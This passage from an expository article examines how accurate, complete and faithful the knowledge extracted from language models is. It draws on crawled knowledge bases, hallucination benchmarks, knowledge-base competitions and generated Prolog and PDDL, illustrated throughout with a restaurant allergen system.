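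GPTKB 1.5 shows no such decline. Ghosh and colleagues sampled 100 triples from each layer beyond the seed. Deeper layers had a smaller share of their entities in Wikidata, but about 75 percent of the triples were true in every sampled layer. They conclude that GPT-4.1's knowledge extends well into the long tail.

That conclusion needs a qualification, because a crawl doesn't fix which facts the model must state. The prompt calls for fewer facts about obscure subjects, and the model can return none. The steady 75 percent is therefore GPT-4.1's accuracy on statements it was free to leave out. The kitchen builder needs an answer for each of 14 allergens in every dish, however hard the question, so accuracy on little-known regional dishes could be much lower than 75 percent.

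In GPTKB 2.0, 36.8 percent of sampled entities had no entry in Wikidata. Hu and colleagues could verify that 90.5 percent of these entities exist, compared with 96 percent of entities overall. This is encouraging, but the triples about an entity that exists could still be wrong.

Most errors are about real things. Ghosh and colleagues went through GPTKB 1.5 by hand until they had 50 triples they could not verify. In 32 of them the object was wrong, but usually closely related to the right answer. In one triple, William McKinley is listed as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, when he had represented the 17th. In nine others, the subject was ambiguous, obscure or non-existent. The last nine had a nonsensical relation, probably because of the merging step. For example, the television series *Connections* "has method" tt0078588, its number in an online film database.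 If those 50 are typical, nearly a fifth of the errors came from the pipeline, so a better model would not remove them.

Accuracy also varies by domain. Ghosh and colleagues found that 75.7 percent of triples about places were true, compared with 70.6 percent in science, 68.9 percent in business and 67.5 percent in sport, the lowest. Business and sport have more numbers and more facts that go out of date. Politics had the highest false rate, 27.3 percent, and no plausible triples. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this reflects the polarised way people talk about politics. However, 8 true and 3 false triples out of 11 would give exactly the figures for politics, so they may be based on only a few triples.

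We can't infer much about accuracy on allergens from any of these averages. In a sample of 1,000 entities from GPTKB 1.5, 60 percent belonged to the humanities, 24 percent to the arts, and about 1 percent to food. None were about health.

### A lower bound on errors

Some errors follow from the way models learn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a minimum error rate for base models, which have been trained only to predict text. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other information.

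It builds on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose someone collects statements of birthdays at random from everything people write. If many people appear exactly once, there are probably many others who have not appeared at all. The share of statements about people who appear once is a good estimate of the chance that the next statement will be about somebody new. A base model trained on this collection has no information about that new person's birthday. If its probabilities reflect this, they are equal for every day of the year, and the date it produces will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

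The bound holds with at least 99 percent probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that are the only example for their question, and m is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for birthdays. If this number varies between questions, m is the smallest one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. For all answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/m, δ is the difference between their total probability in the model and their total probability in the text it learned from. Training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities up or down.

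For example, if 20 million of 100 million birthday statements are about people who appear only once, and δ = 0, then s is 0.2, the second term is about 0.005 and the third is about 0.015. The model therefore gets at least 18 percent of birthdays wrong. With only a million statements and the same s, the third term grows to 0.118, and the minimum error rate falls to about 8 percent.

The proof assumes that the training text has no errors, that there is one way to write each answer, and that users ask about each person as often as the text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher where these assumptions fail. The proof also assumes that the facts follow no pattern, and error rates should be lower where they do. Marzipan's ingredients, for example, are related to its taste, recipes and price, so a model can often infer an ingredient it has never read about. A particular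 restaurant's opening date, like a person's birthday, is much harder to infer.

The bound also allows for a model that makes no errors. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make none, and neither would a program that looked up a fixed list of facts and declined all other questions. Neither would match the training text, in which people mostly state birthdays rather than admit they don't know them, which would make δ too large for the bound to guarantee anything. Base models do not behave like this, but later training can teach a model to decline.

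Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage developers from training models to say "I don't know". Of ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for that answer, so a guess could only raise the score. The tenth gave at most partial credit. They propose telling the model how sure it must be to answer, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a threshold of 90 percent, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and declining scores zero, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90 percent sure. Permission to decline may not be enough to stop a model from guessing. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

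Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that in their framework a model can instead avoid errors by giving up calibration, but only if it never produces a statement that was absent from its training data. They call the probability of producing such a statement the innovation rate. If the innovation rate is 10 percent and at most one in a million unseen statements is true, their theorem gives a 99 percent probability that at least 9.99 percent of the model's output is false. This bound does not depend on the amount of training data, unlike an earlier form, which weakened as the data grew and so left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate errors.

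The theorem's pessimistic result depends on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model trained on the ingredients of Battenberg cake and marzipan can infer with good reason that the cake contains almond, even if that statement was not in its training text. The theorem applies to guesses, but builders who need statements beyond the training text mostly want inferences like this one. Das and Srivastava's experiment does not settle how far the result applies in practice, because they used very simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews and asked judges whether each new sentence could be a review, not whether it was true. They also point out that feedback on a model's output may reduce errors even if the model keeps producing new statements.

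### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has measured guessing since November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model writes the test's questions from reliable sources, which makes it easy to add new ones. The first version had 6,000 questions on business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A right answer raises the score, a wrong one lowers it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. When the test came out, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

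In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals).

The rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it does not answer correctly. It is lowest for two Google models, at 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis measured 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in late October and 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both at maximum effort. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51 percent, compared with 92 percent for its predecessor.

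The net score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Together with the hallucination rate, it gives the approximate number of right and wrong answers. A hallucination rate of 50 percent does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, gets about 59 questions in 100 right and 5 wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, with a net score of 48, gets about 65 right and 17 wrong. A knowledge base made from Carbon's answers would be about 93 percent accurate. One made from Opus's answers would be about 79 percent accurate but would contain more true entries. The questions are deliberately hard, so both models should do better on common ingredients.

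A model with very little knowledge can also have a low rate if it responds that it doesn't know. On the older version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1 percent.

A model that declines more often does not automatically make the kitchen system safer. If the model declines to say whether Worcestershire sauce contains fish and the script leaves the entry out, the system still treats fish as absent, and the guest with the fish allergy gets Welsh rarebit made with the sauce. The builder has to store "unknown" as a separate answer and have the system warn the cook whenever it comes up.

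## Completeness: what the model leaves out

Completeness is the share of the relevant truths that a knowledge base states. Suppose there are 50 cases in which an ingredient in the kitchen system contains one of the 14 allergens, and the file records 45 of them. The file is 90 percent complete, though it could still be 100 percent accurate.

To measure completeness, someone has to establish what a full list would contain. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, compare the knowledge base with an ideal one that holds every true statement of the chosen kind:

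completeness = true statements in the knowledge base ÷ true statements in the ideal one

Completeness can be measured only when it's clear what belongs on the full list, as it is for the members of the United Nations or the allergens in a sauce. It isn't clear for Albert Einstein's hobbies, because he played the violin but nobody can say whether going for walks counts too. A builder can therefore measure how complete a model's allergen information is for a fixed menu, but hardly for "European restaurant dishes", because nobody can say exactly which dishes that includes.

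### Closed and open worlds

A reasoning system needs a rule for handling statements that are missing from its knowledge base. The closed-world assumption treats them as false, while the open-world assumption treats them as unknown. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of an entry for Marie Curie that lists only Polish citizenship. If asked whether she was an Australian citizen, a closed-world system answers "no" and an open-world system answers "unknown". The "no" is correct, but the closed-world system would also answer "no" if asked about French citizenship, which she held.

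The kitchen system makes the closed-world assumption, so it treats any fact it has no entry for as false. It had no entry for the anchovies in the Welsh rarebit, so it gave an unqualified "no" when asked whether the dish contained fish. It also answers "no" for the Battenberg cake. That answer is correct, but it too rests on a missing entry, so the cook can't tell the correct answer from the wrong one.

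An open-world system that holds only positive facts would avoid the false "no" because it would never answer "no". Any fact it lacks might still be true, so it would answer "unknown" even for fish in the cake. A cook would then get a warning about every dish and soon ignore the warnings.

A builder can instead apply the closed-world assumption only where the knowledge base is marked as complete. For example, someone who has checked an ingredient's label against all 14 allergens marks that ingredient's allergen list as complete. If no ingredient in a dish is recorded as containing an allergen, the system answers "no" only when every ingredient's list is marked complete, and "unknown" otherwise. If a language model supplies the marks, they are closed-book statements like any others, and a wrong one can make the system answer "no" when the dish contains the allergen.

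### Repeated crawls of one topic

The GPTKB 1.0 crawl was stopped after ten layers, so it could not show whether the model would eventually produce nothing new. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) restricted the same kind of crawl to three topics small enough to finish: ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40, an index of German shares. Each topic was run ten times on GPT-4.1-mini with identical prompts and the randomness setting at zero. All 30 crawls ended by themselves. The Babylon crawls took about three hours each and produced 1,670 entities on average.

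Other models did not always stop. Giordano and Razniewski cut off any crawl that was still running after 96 hours.

| Model, on ancient Babylon in English | Crawls that ended | Average entities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 of 10 | 1,670 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 2 | 960 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 of 2 | 737 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 of 2 | 440,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 2 | 190,000 |
| Teuken 7B | 0 of 2 | 5,199 |

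Much of the excess was worthless. Llama 4 Scout's output included the Central Bank of Iraq, founded in 1947. Teuken, a European open model, kept adding a syllable to a king's name, and the script counted each longer version as a new entity.

Whether the crawl ended also depended on the language of the prompt. With GPT-4.1-mini, it ended in English, Russian, Spanish, Turkish, Swedish, Arabic and Polish, but not in Italian, German or French. In Italian, the model went from "government of Elam" to "government of Elam during the Babylonian period" and kept generating similar variations.

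A crawl can end before it is complete. It stops when the model produces no new names on the topic, which happened with GPT-4.1-mini after 412 entities in Turkish and 6,016 in Russian. Some of the Russian entities may be duplicates or inventions, since the study did not check whether anything was true, but the Turkish crawl probably missed a lot that the model could produce in another language.

Even between two English crawls of Babylon, only a third of all the names found appeared in both. For two crawls of 1,670 entities each, that is about 830 shared names, or half of each crawl. When names with nearly the same meaning also counted as matches, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk", 58 percent of the entities in one crawl had a match in the other.

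Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the model's knowledge is consistent but variably expressed. However, different wording seems to explain only a small part of the variation they found. Of 1,060 names that appeared in the first crawl but not the second, only 152 had a close match in meaning. The true number is probably higher because their threshold for a match was strict, but many entities really were absent from the second crawl.

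Some entities went missing because a crawl reaches each entity through a fact about another one. Humbaba, a monster in the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, was absent from the second crawl because the model omitted the fact that had led to him in the first. Anything that a crawl can reach only through a missing entity is missing too. The number of facts per entity also varied. The model gave 14 triples about King Hammurabi in one crawl and 40 in another, including the same 14.

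Well-known entities were more stable. Of the entities in the most popular quarter, measured by how many statements Wikidata has about them, 72 percent had a match in meaning in another crawl, compared with 49 percent of entities absent from Wikidata.

Giordano and Razniewski recommend keeping only what several crawls have in common to get a more stable result. The entities common to three crawls matched those common to another three in 75 percent of cases, but each set held only 560 to 690 entities, well under half the number in a single crawl. A builder worried about missing allergens would do better to pool the crawls and check the additional entries.

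### Estimating the gap from two runs

The overlap between two runs can also give an estimate of how much both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second.

Suppose a builder asks a model twice for the allergens in a menu. The first run gives 40 true facts and the second gives 36, with 30 in both. The second run therefore found 30 of the first run's 40 facts, or 75 percent. If it found 75 percent of all the facts there are, and it found 36, the total is

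36 ÷ 0.75 = (40 × 36) ÷ 30 = 48

Together the runs found 40 + 36 − 30 = 46 different facts. By this estimate, two are missing and completeness is about 96 percent.

The calculation assumes that the second run was as likely to state a fact the first run missed as one the first run stated. This is false for language models, because they tend to repeat well-known facts and omit obscure ones. Suppose the menu has 24 well-known facts, which both runs state, and 32 obscure ones. The first run states 16 of the obscure facts, the second states 12, and 6 of these are in both. The runs again state 40 and 36 facts, with 30 in common, so the estimate is still 48. The true number is 56, so the two runs together missed ten facts, rather than the two that the estimate implies.

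The estimate is best read as a minimum, because it also misses facts that the model never states. If the model always omits the anchovies in Worcestershire sauce, that fact affects none of the three counts, however often the builder repeats the run. Using a different model for the second run helps only with gaps the two models don't share, and models trained on similar text will have some gaps in common.

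The estimate is a minimum only if the builder has first removed false entries and merged duplicates. Invented entities and odd wordings seldom turn up twice, so they reduce the overlap and raise the estimate. For two Babylon crawls of 1,670 entities, the same calculation gives a total of about 3,400 when entities are matched by exact name and about 2,900 when they are matched by meaning.

Sometimes a published total makes the estimate unnecessary. Razniewski and colleagues suggest looking for sentences that state, for example, how many people have won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and comparing that number with the number of winners in the knowledge base. This comparison shows how many winners are missing but not which ones.

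### Beyond the reference works

Reference works have gaps too, so a checker can't use them to find everything a model has left out or even to check everything it has stated. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had three models write encyclopedias from memory. Each model started with Vannevar Bush, as GPTKB does. For each subject, it drafted an outline, wrote an article and marked links in the text. After a filter removed duplicates and overly general terms, the remaining links became the subjects of further articles. GPT-5-mini wrote roughly a million articles, and Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 wrote roughly 120,000 each.

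To check an article, another language model extracted up to ten separate claims from it. A script searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so the article could not influence what it found. The checking model then labeled each claim as supported, refuted or not settled by the evidence.

In a random sample of 1,000 articles written by GPT-5-mini, 433 were about subjects without a Wikipedia page. Saeed and Razniewski searched 133 selected web domains, including academic publishers and government sites, for evidence on these subjects and found usable pages for 311 of them.

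| Subjects | Supported | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 567 with a Wikipedia page, checked against it | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| 311 without one, checked against other web pages | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

*LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a companion paper about the project's website, describes the dominant failure as "silence, not error". "Silence" here means that the evidence neither supports nor refutes a claim, not that the model left something out.

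This result means that anywhere from 57.6 to 99.4 percent of the claims about the 311 subjects could be true. Better evidence sometimes confirms an unsettled claim. For the article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia left six of ten claims unsettled, and web pages supported five of those six. But a low refuted rate is weak evidence that a model invents little about obscure subjects. If it makes up a prize for a forgotten engineer, hardly any page will state that the engineer never won it. The figures exclude the remaining 122 subjects, for which the search found no usable evidence.

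The choice of model affects which subjects the encyclopedias cover. When Saeed and Razniewski compared the first 120,000 articles from each model, only 7.3 percent of subjects appeared in all three collections. But a missing article doesn't show that a model lacked the knowledge to write it, because the models chose which links to include and the comparison stopped long before they ran out of subjects.

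### Listing every answer, or none

A fairer test of completeness fixes the question and the full answer in advance, as LM-KBC 2025 and its successor, the AKBC (2026) shared task, do. In both competitions, a system receives a subject and a relation and has to list every correct object without searching the web. The number of correct objects varies. The Dominican Republic has a land border with one country, Haiti. Mauritius has no land borders, so the right answer is an empty list. The Turing Award has dozens of winners.

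The score for each question is F1, which penalises both missing and false answers:

F1 = 2 × correct answers ÷ (answers given + answers on the official list)

Greece, for example, borders Albania, North Macedonia, Bulgaria and Turkey. A system that lists the first three and adds Serbia scores 2 × 3 ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.75. If the right answer is an empty list, an empty list scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

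*LM-KBC 2025* (Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning system scored 0.444 overall, compared with 0.212 for the organisers' baseline (*Combining Self-Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Divide-and-Conquer for Language Model-Based Knowledge Base Construction*, 2025). The system in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) scored 0.684 against a baseline of 0.296. It came third, according to AKBC's *11th Workshop on Automated Knowledge Base Construction* (2026).

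| Relation | LM-KBC 2025 winner | Khalil and Mourad, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that share a land border | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Stock exchanges where a company is listed | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Area of a place | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| City where a person died | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Winners of an award | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Capacity of a venue | 0.09 | 0.32 |

The two years' scores are not strictly comparable, because all the 2025 entrants had to use the same model with 8 billion parameters, while the 2026 rules allowed up to 32 billion. The organisers had also corrected the data and added alternative names for the answers by 2026. Neither competition admitted the leading commercial models, so the scores are weak evidence of how those would do. The small models that competed got nearly all the questions about borders right, but they still had trouble with long lists of prizewinners and the capacities of stadiums.

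F1 doesn't show whether a low score comes from omissions or from errors. On areas, one 2025 system had 98 percent accuracy and 3 percent completeness, evidently because it rarely answered and the scoring treats an empty list as free of errors. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a benchmark of obscure questions with several right answers, measures errors and omissions separately. It counts an answer as failed if it contains anything false, then reports the share of the remaining answers that are complete.

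Khalil and Mourad gave Google's base model Gemma 3 27B a few finished lines, such as "The total area of Lake Victoria is 68800 square kilometres", followed by an unfinished one for it to continue. They sampled 64 to 256 continuations and kept the answers that recurred. The version that Google had trained to follow instructions scored only 0.568 in its chat format. In a test on 100 areas, the base model produced the right figure at least once for 95, and the chat version for 69. The gap was much smaller for an earlier Gemma model of the same size, so it depends on how the developer trained the model. A builder who tries only the chat version may still wrongly conclude that the model lacks the facts it leaves out.

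Splitting a question into parts also helps. In *REAP*, Bui, Do and Nguyen (2026) describe their AKBC entry, which scored 0.62. They asked the model for a country's neighbours in each of the four compass directions and for award winners by period. When they replaced these with single questions, the validation score for awards fell from 0.25 to zero.

When a builder already has some of the entries in a list, it is safer to ask the model for the whole list and merge the two than to show it those entries and ask for the rest. Schrader, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Canonical Order Problem*, tested models on 37 lists with agreed contents, including the planets, the popes and the states of Germany. The models did best when the prompt supplied the first item in the usual order, such as alphabetical or chronological order. They omitted more items and made more mistakes when they had to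 continue from a shuffled selection. For example, Gemma 3 12B usually lists all 16 German states in alphabetical order, but tends to leave out Bremen when it is given a random nine and has to complete the list.

### Negative facts and exceptions

An empty list is a negative fact, because it means nothing has the given relation to the subject. Khalil and Mourad's system returned an empty list for 89 percent of the questions that had no answer, but only 72 percent of its empty lists were correct. A closed-world knowledge base treats anything it doesn't contain as false, so the other 28 percent would become false denials.

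How well a model handles questions that have no answer depends partly on the answer format. In *Prompting as Probing*, Alivanistos, Báez Santamaría and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 examples that used "None" instead of an empty list. The score for companies' parent organisations rose from 0.59 to 0.77, because many companies have no parent. The score for countries' neighbours fell slightly.

Storing every negative fact is usually impossible because, for example, the list of things Marie Curie did not discover is practically endless. Razniewski and colleagues suggest recording only the negative facts that a reader might get wrong or find notable, such as that Switzerland is not a member of the European Union. The kitchen is an unusually easy case because 500 ingredients and 14 allergens give only 7,000 questions, so a script can ask the model all of them and store every answer. The model can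 still wrongly answer "no" about the anchovies, but a checker can then compare the stored answer with the label.

Exceptions to rules are easy to miss. "Chips contain no gluten" is a reasonable rule for potatoes fried in oil, but it fails if the kitchen has used the same oil for battered fish. Someone who asks a model only for the ingredients of chips will get potatoes and oil, which are both correct, but no mention of shared oil.

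Medicine has many rules of this kind, because a drug that treats one disease may be dangerous for a patient who also has another. *CLADE* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 600 facts about which diseases drugs treat and 600 about the conditions in which doctors must not use them. The model was right on about 51 percent of the treatments and 24 percent of the warnings. Wikipedia's articles on the drugs mentioned the disease for 101 of the 600 treatments, but the condition for only 40 of the 600 warnings. That difference in coverage can't fully explain the lower accuracy on warnings, because even when the article mentioned the condition, the model was right only 33 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for treatments. Larger models should do better on both, but a builder can't assume that a model's accuracy on what drugs treat also applies to when they do harm.

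## Faithful formalization: whether rules and models mean what they should

A model's answer may mention that shared oil carries gluten to the chips, but the exception can still get lost when the answer is turned into a rule. Formal text therefore has to meet two standards. It has mechanical validity if it parses, runs and breaks no rule of its language, and fidelity if it agrees with the statement or situation it is meant to represent. A program can establish validity from the file alone, but judging fidelity requires comparing the file with something outside it.

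All three formal versions in this invented table are valid Prolog, but none means the same as its sentence. The symbol `\+` means that Prolog cannot derive what follows it.

| Sentence | Formal version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The dark chocolate may contain milk. | `contains(dark_chocolate, milk).` | A vegan who doesn't mind traces can't have any dessert made with the chocolate |
| A dish is safe if it does not contain the allergen, unless the kitchen fries it in shared oil. | `safe(D, A) :- dish(D), allergen(A), \+ contains(D, A).` | Chips from the fish fryer pass as safe for a guest with a fish allergy |
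| Marzipan contains almond. | `contains(almond, marzipan).` | The Battenberg cake passes as free of almond |

In the last row, the system looks for something that marzipan contains, finds nothing and answers "no". It will also conclude that a frangipane tart contains marzipan, because the tart is made with almonds.

A formal entry can be faithful to a statement and still be false. For example, `contains(tahini, peanut)` faithfully translates the false sentence "tahini contains peanut". In closed-book elicitation, the model often writes the formal text directly, so the checker has no source sentence and must compare the text with the situation itself. Fidelity is also hard to score because a situation can have several correct formal versions. For example, a builder could record traces of milk as a separate "may contain" relation or as a probability.

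### Game models that run but don't match

Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, asked whether valid formal models are also faithful. Five language models turned descriptions of situations into stochastic games. Each game lists the players, the possible states, the actions open to each player, the probability of each next state, and what each player can see. A planning program can then work out good moves from the game, but it has no access to the original description, so it cannot detect what the game leaves out.

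The main test used nine small games with known rules. Each language model formalized each game three times, which gave 135 formalizations. A program ran each one and checked, for instance, that the probabilities added up to one and that every state mentioned existed, and all but one passed.

The researchers had also written a reference version of each game. A second program matched up the players, states and actions, so that different names didn't matter, and compared what could happen within three moves of the start. It measured coverage, the share of the reference's structure that the generated game reproduces, and precision, the share of the generated game's structure that the reference supports. F1, which the AKBC competition uses to score lists of answers, combines the two:

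F1 = 2 × coverage × precision ÷ (coverage + precision)

Suppose a reference has 10 equally important transitions, and a generated game has 40, including 8 of those 10. Coverage is 0.8, precision is 0.2 and F1 is 0.32.

The mean F1 was 0.366 and the median 0.178. Only 28 of the 134 valid games matched their reference exactly.

| Model | Coverage | Precision | Mean F1 | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
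| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 of 27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 of 27 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 of 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 of 27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 of 27 |

Coverage is higher than precision for every model, so Djaffal and colleagues conclude that the main error is added structure. The clearest case is a bidding game in which the reference has two possible bids and the instructions ruled out inventing others. In one run, Claude Opus 5 produced a game with four bids and 101 states, which scored 0.04. The extra bids change which strategies the players can coordinate on, so a planner would solve a different problem. For the other four models, though, coverage exceeds precision by only 2 to 8 points, and their coverage scores imply that they also left out around half of the reference or more.

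The F1 of 0.366 may understate how much of the structure was right, because a game can have several correct formalizations and the score accepts only one. When Djaffal and colleagues tested the scoring on ten simple models they had written by hand, three scored only 0.68 to 0.78 because they divided events more finely than the reference did. A more lenient comparison of the 135 generated games gave the five language models average scores between 0.52 and 0.82. The researchers also switched off the reasoning that current language models usually do before they answer, so the same models may do better in normal use.

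Nobody has yet established how many of the differences are real errors. The researchers planned to have people mark which features each formal model must, may and must not include, but had not run that review. Instead, a program checked each game against a list of criteria. All 135 games passed, including the one that had failed the mechanical audit, so the list could not be used to separate good games from bad ones.

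The pattern reversed in open-ended situations, such as decisions about scarce resources. Only 104 of 135 results were valid. Four of the five models had high precision (0.77 to 0.86) but low coverage (0.21 to 0.38), so they omitted most of what the researchers expected. Irrelevant wording may also have changed the results. In one scenario, a robot in a personnel department receives an anonymous complaint without evidence. Llama's version let the robot go from analysing the evidence to taking action in two steps when the location label was "Crowded India", but required a chain of 16 states when it was "USA (Native American)". Each condition had only one sample, so the difference could be chance.

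### Planning models and their missing conditions

Planning programs usually read PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL domain lists the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which hold afterwards. A separate problem file lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal, and the planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. For the kitchen, frying might look like this:

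```
(:action fry
  :parameters (?food ?fryer)
  :precondition (and (raw ?food) (clean ?fryer))
  :effect (and (cooked ?food) (not (raw ?food))
               (not (clean ?fryer))))
```

The frying action requires raw food and a fryer with clean oil. Afterwards the food is cooked and the oil is no longer clean, so the planner has to schedule an oil change between the prawns and the chips. If the model omits the effect on the oil, the file still parses and the planner still finds a plan, but a shorter one that fries the chips straight after the prawns without changing the oil.

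Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2WORLD*, measured how often language models make such mistakes. They collected 103 PDDL domains, kept two as examples and tested 16 models on the rest. The English descriptions explained what each action was for but deliberately left out its preconditions and effects. Models had to work these out, so the benchmark tests knowledge of how actions work as well as skill in PDDL. Scores rose consistently when the descriptions stated the preconditions and effects.

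The best model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote a valid file for 72.3 percent of the domains on the first attempt. Its F1 against the reference files was 57.6 percent for preconditions and 58.8 percent for effects. After up to three rounds of correction using the validator's error messages, it had a valid file for 89.1 percent of the domains, and its F1 rose to 65.0 percent for preconditions and 67.3 percent for effects.

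Correction improved validity much more than fidelity. Invalid files evidently count as zero in these averages, so the files that were valid from the start must have averaged about 80 percent on preconditions. Correction made another 16.8 percent of the files valid but raised the average by only 7.4 points, which means the repaired files averaged about 44 percent. The repaired files may have covered harder domains, but an error message about a missing bracket also gives the model no information about a missing precondition.

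Similarity to the reference text cannot replace these scores. Llama 3.1 70B wrote no valid files, yet its text was 83.6 percent similar to the references, almost the same as DeepSeek-R1's 84.3 percent.

The researchers checked Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors by hand and found that most were missing preconditions or effects. In a preliminary experiment, they had tested whether a language model could find errors of meaning in domain files. People and a model independently judged domains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. The model was right 55 percent of the time and found only 45 percent of the faulty domains. Its agreement with the human judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.10, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

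### What later systems achieve

Language models now do well when they only have to translate a goal into an existing PDDL domain. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested models on goals that video game testers had written in informal English. Every model was right more than 92 percent of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96 percent.

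Writing the actions as well is harder. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used several GPT-4.1-mini agents on the Text2World benchmark. One searched the web for missing background, another wrote the domain, and two more tested it. The agents produced valid files 93.1 percent of the time, compared with 45.5 percent when the same model wrote the domain in a single pass. F1 for preconditions rose from 33.9 to 63.7 percent, mostly because more files were valid. Among valid files alone, the score works out at about 68 percent with the agents and 75 percent without them, though the agents' valid files include harder domains. Because the system searched the web, its result does not measure closed-book knowledge.

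*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of the single reference by testing what a plan does. A language model writes the domain and the problem file, a planner finds a plan, and a simulator with the correct rules carries it out. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the plan worked for 95 of 106 problems, or 89.6 percent. In one of the four test domains, a robot sorts coloured rings onto pegs. This domain was new, so the model can't have memorized it, and the success rate was 93.3 percent.

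Laule and colleagues also removed some of the system's checks to find out what each contributed.

| Checks available to the model | Invalid file | No plan found | Plan fails | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing tools only | 12 | 7 | 19 | 68 |
| Syntax checker and planner added | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| Plan critic added as well | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |

The syntax checker and the planner removed most of the invalid and unsolvable files, but the number of failing plans rose because some of the repaired files ran but were wrong. The plan critic reduced that number. It is a second call to the language model, which receives the English description and the finished plan but not the PDDL. It could detect, for example, that a plan moves a ring lying underneath another ring. How well the critic works depends on the model used. Gemma 4 31B often failed to point out such problems, and 31 of the 106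 plans failed with that model.

A working plan is limited evidence that a domain is correct, because it tests only the actions it uses, in the order it uses them. If a domain lacks the rule about clean oil, a plan that fries one batch of chips will still work. Each version of the system also ran only once per problem, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

### Prolog programs and ontologies

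Garrido-Merchán and Puente report accuracy of over 99 percent for their Prolog files, but this figure measures something narrower than fidelity. They took 25 famous topics, drew ten random lines from the file for each, and compared them with encyclopedias and academic sources. Two of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 250 lines were wrong, as was one of GPT-4.1's. Both of Claude's errors were in form: a recursive relation and a malformed year in a line about Thomas Aquinas. An automatic comparison with Wikidata first confirmed only 36 of 76 facts, largely because it matched names to the wrong entries, such as Hamlet to the 1948 film. After the researchers corrected the matches, the comparison could decide 62 facts, and 60 of them were right.

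To test whether such files run, they loaded 25 more into Prolog and queried each for any one concept. All 25 passed, but the test only requires a file to parse and name one concept. None of these tests covers rules. The files contain relations called "implies" and "causes", but Prolog stores an entry like `implies(justice, harmony)` as an ordinary fact and derives nothing from it unless someone adds a rule defining what follows from an implication.

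Programs that have to derive an answer do far worse, at least when a small model writes them. In *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Generated Formal Knowledge* (Haurel, Brun and d'Aquin, 2026), a model with 14 billion parameters wrote a Prolog program for each of 100 medical cases. Each program was supposed to produce a diagnosis when run, which GPT-4o then compared with the expected answer. None of the programs produced the right diagnosis; 58 derived a wrong one, 23 failed while running, and 19 had too many syntax errors to load.

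The model had also answered each case in ordinary language. According to GPT-4o, the programs that returned a diagnosis agreed with that answer about 71 percent of the time. If those judgements are correct, most of these programs faithfully expressed the model's conclusion, which was wrong. A better translation into Prolog would not have helped in those cases, though it might have helped where the program and the ordinary-language answer disagreed.

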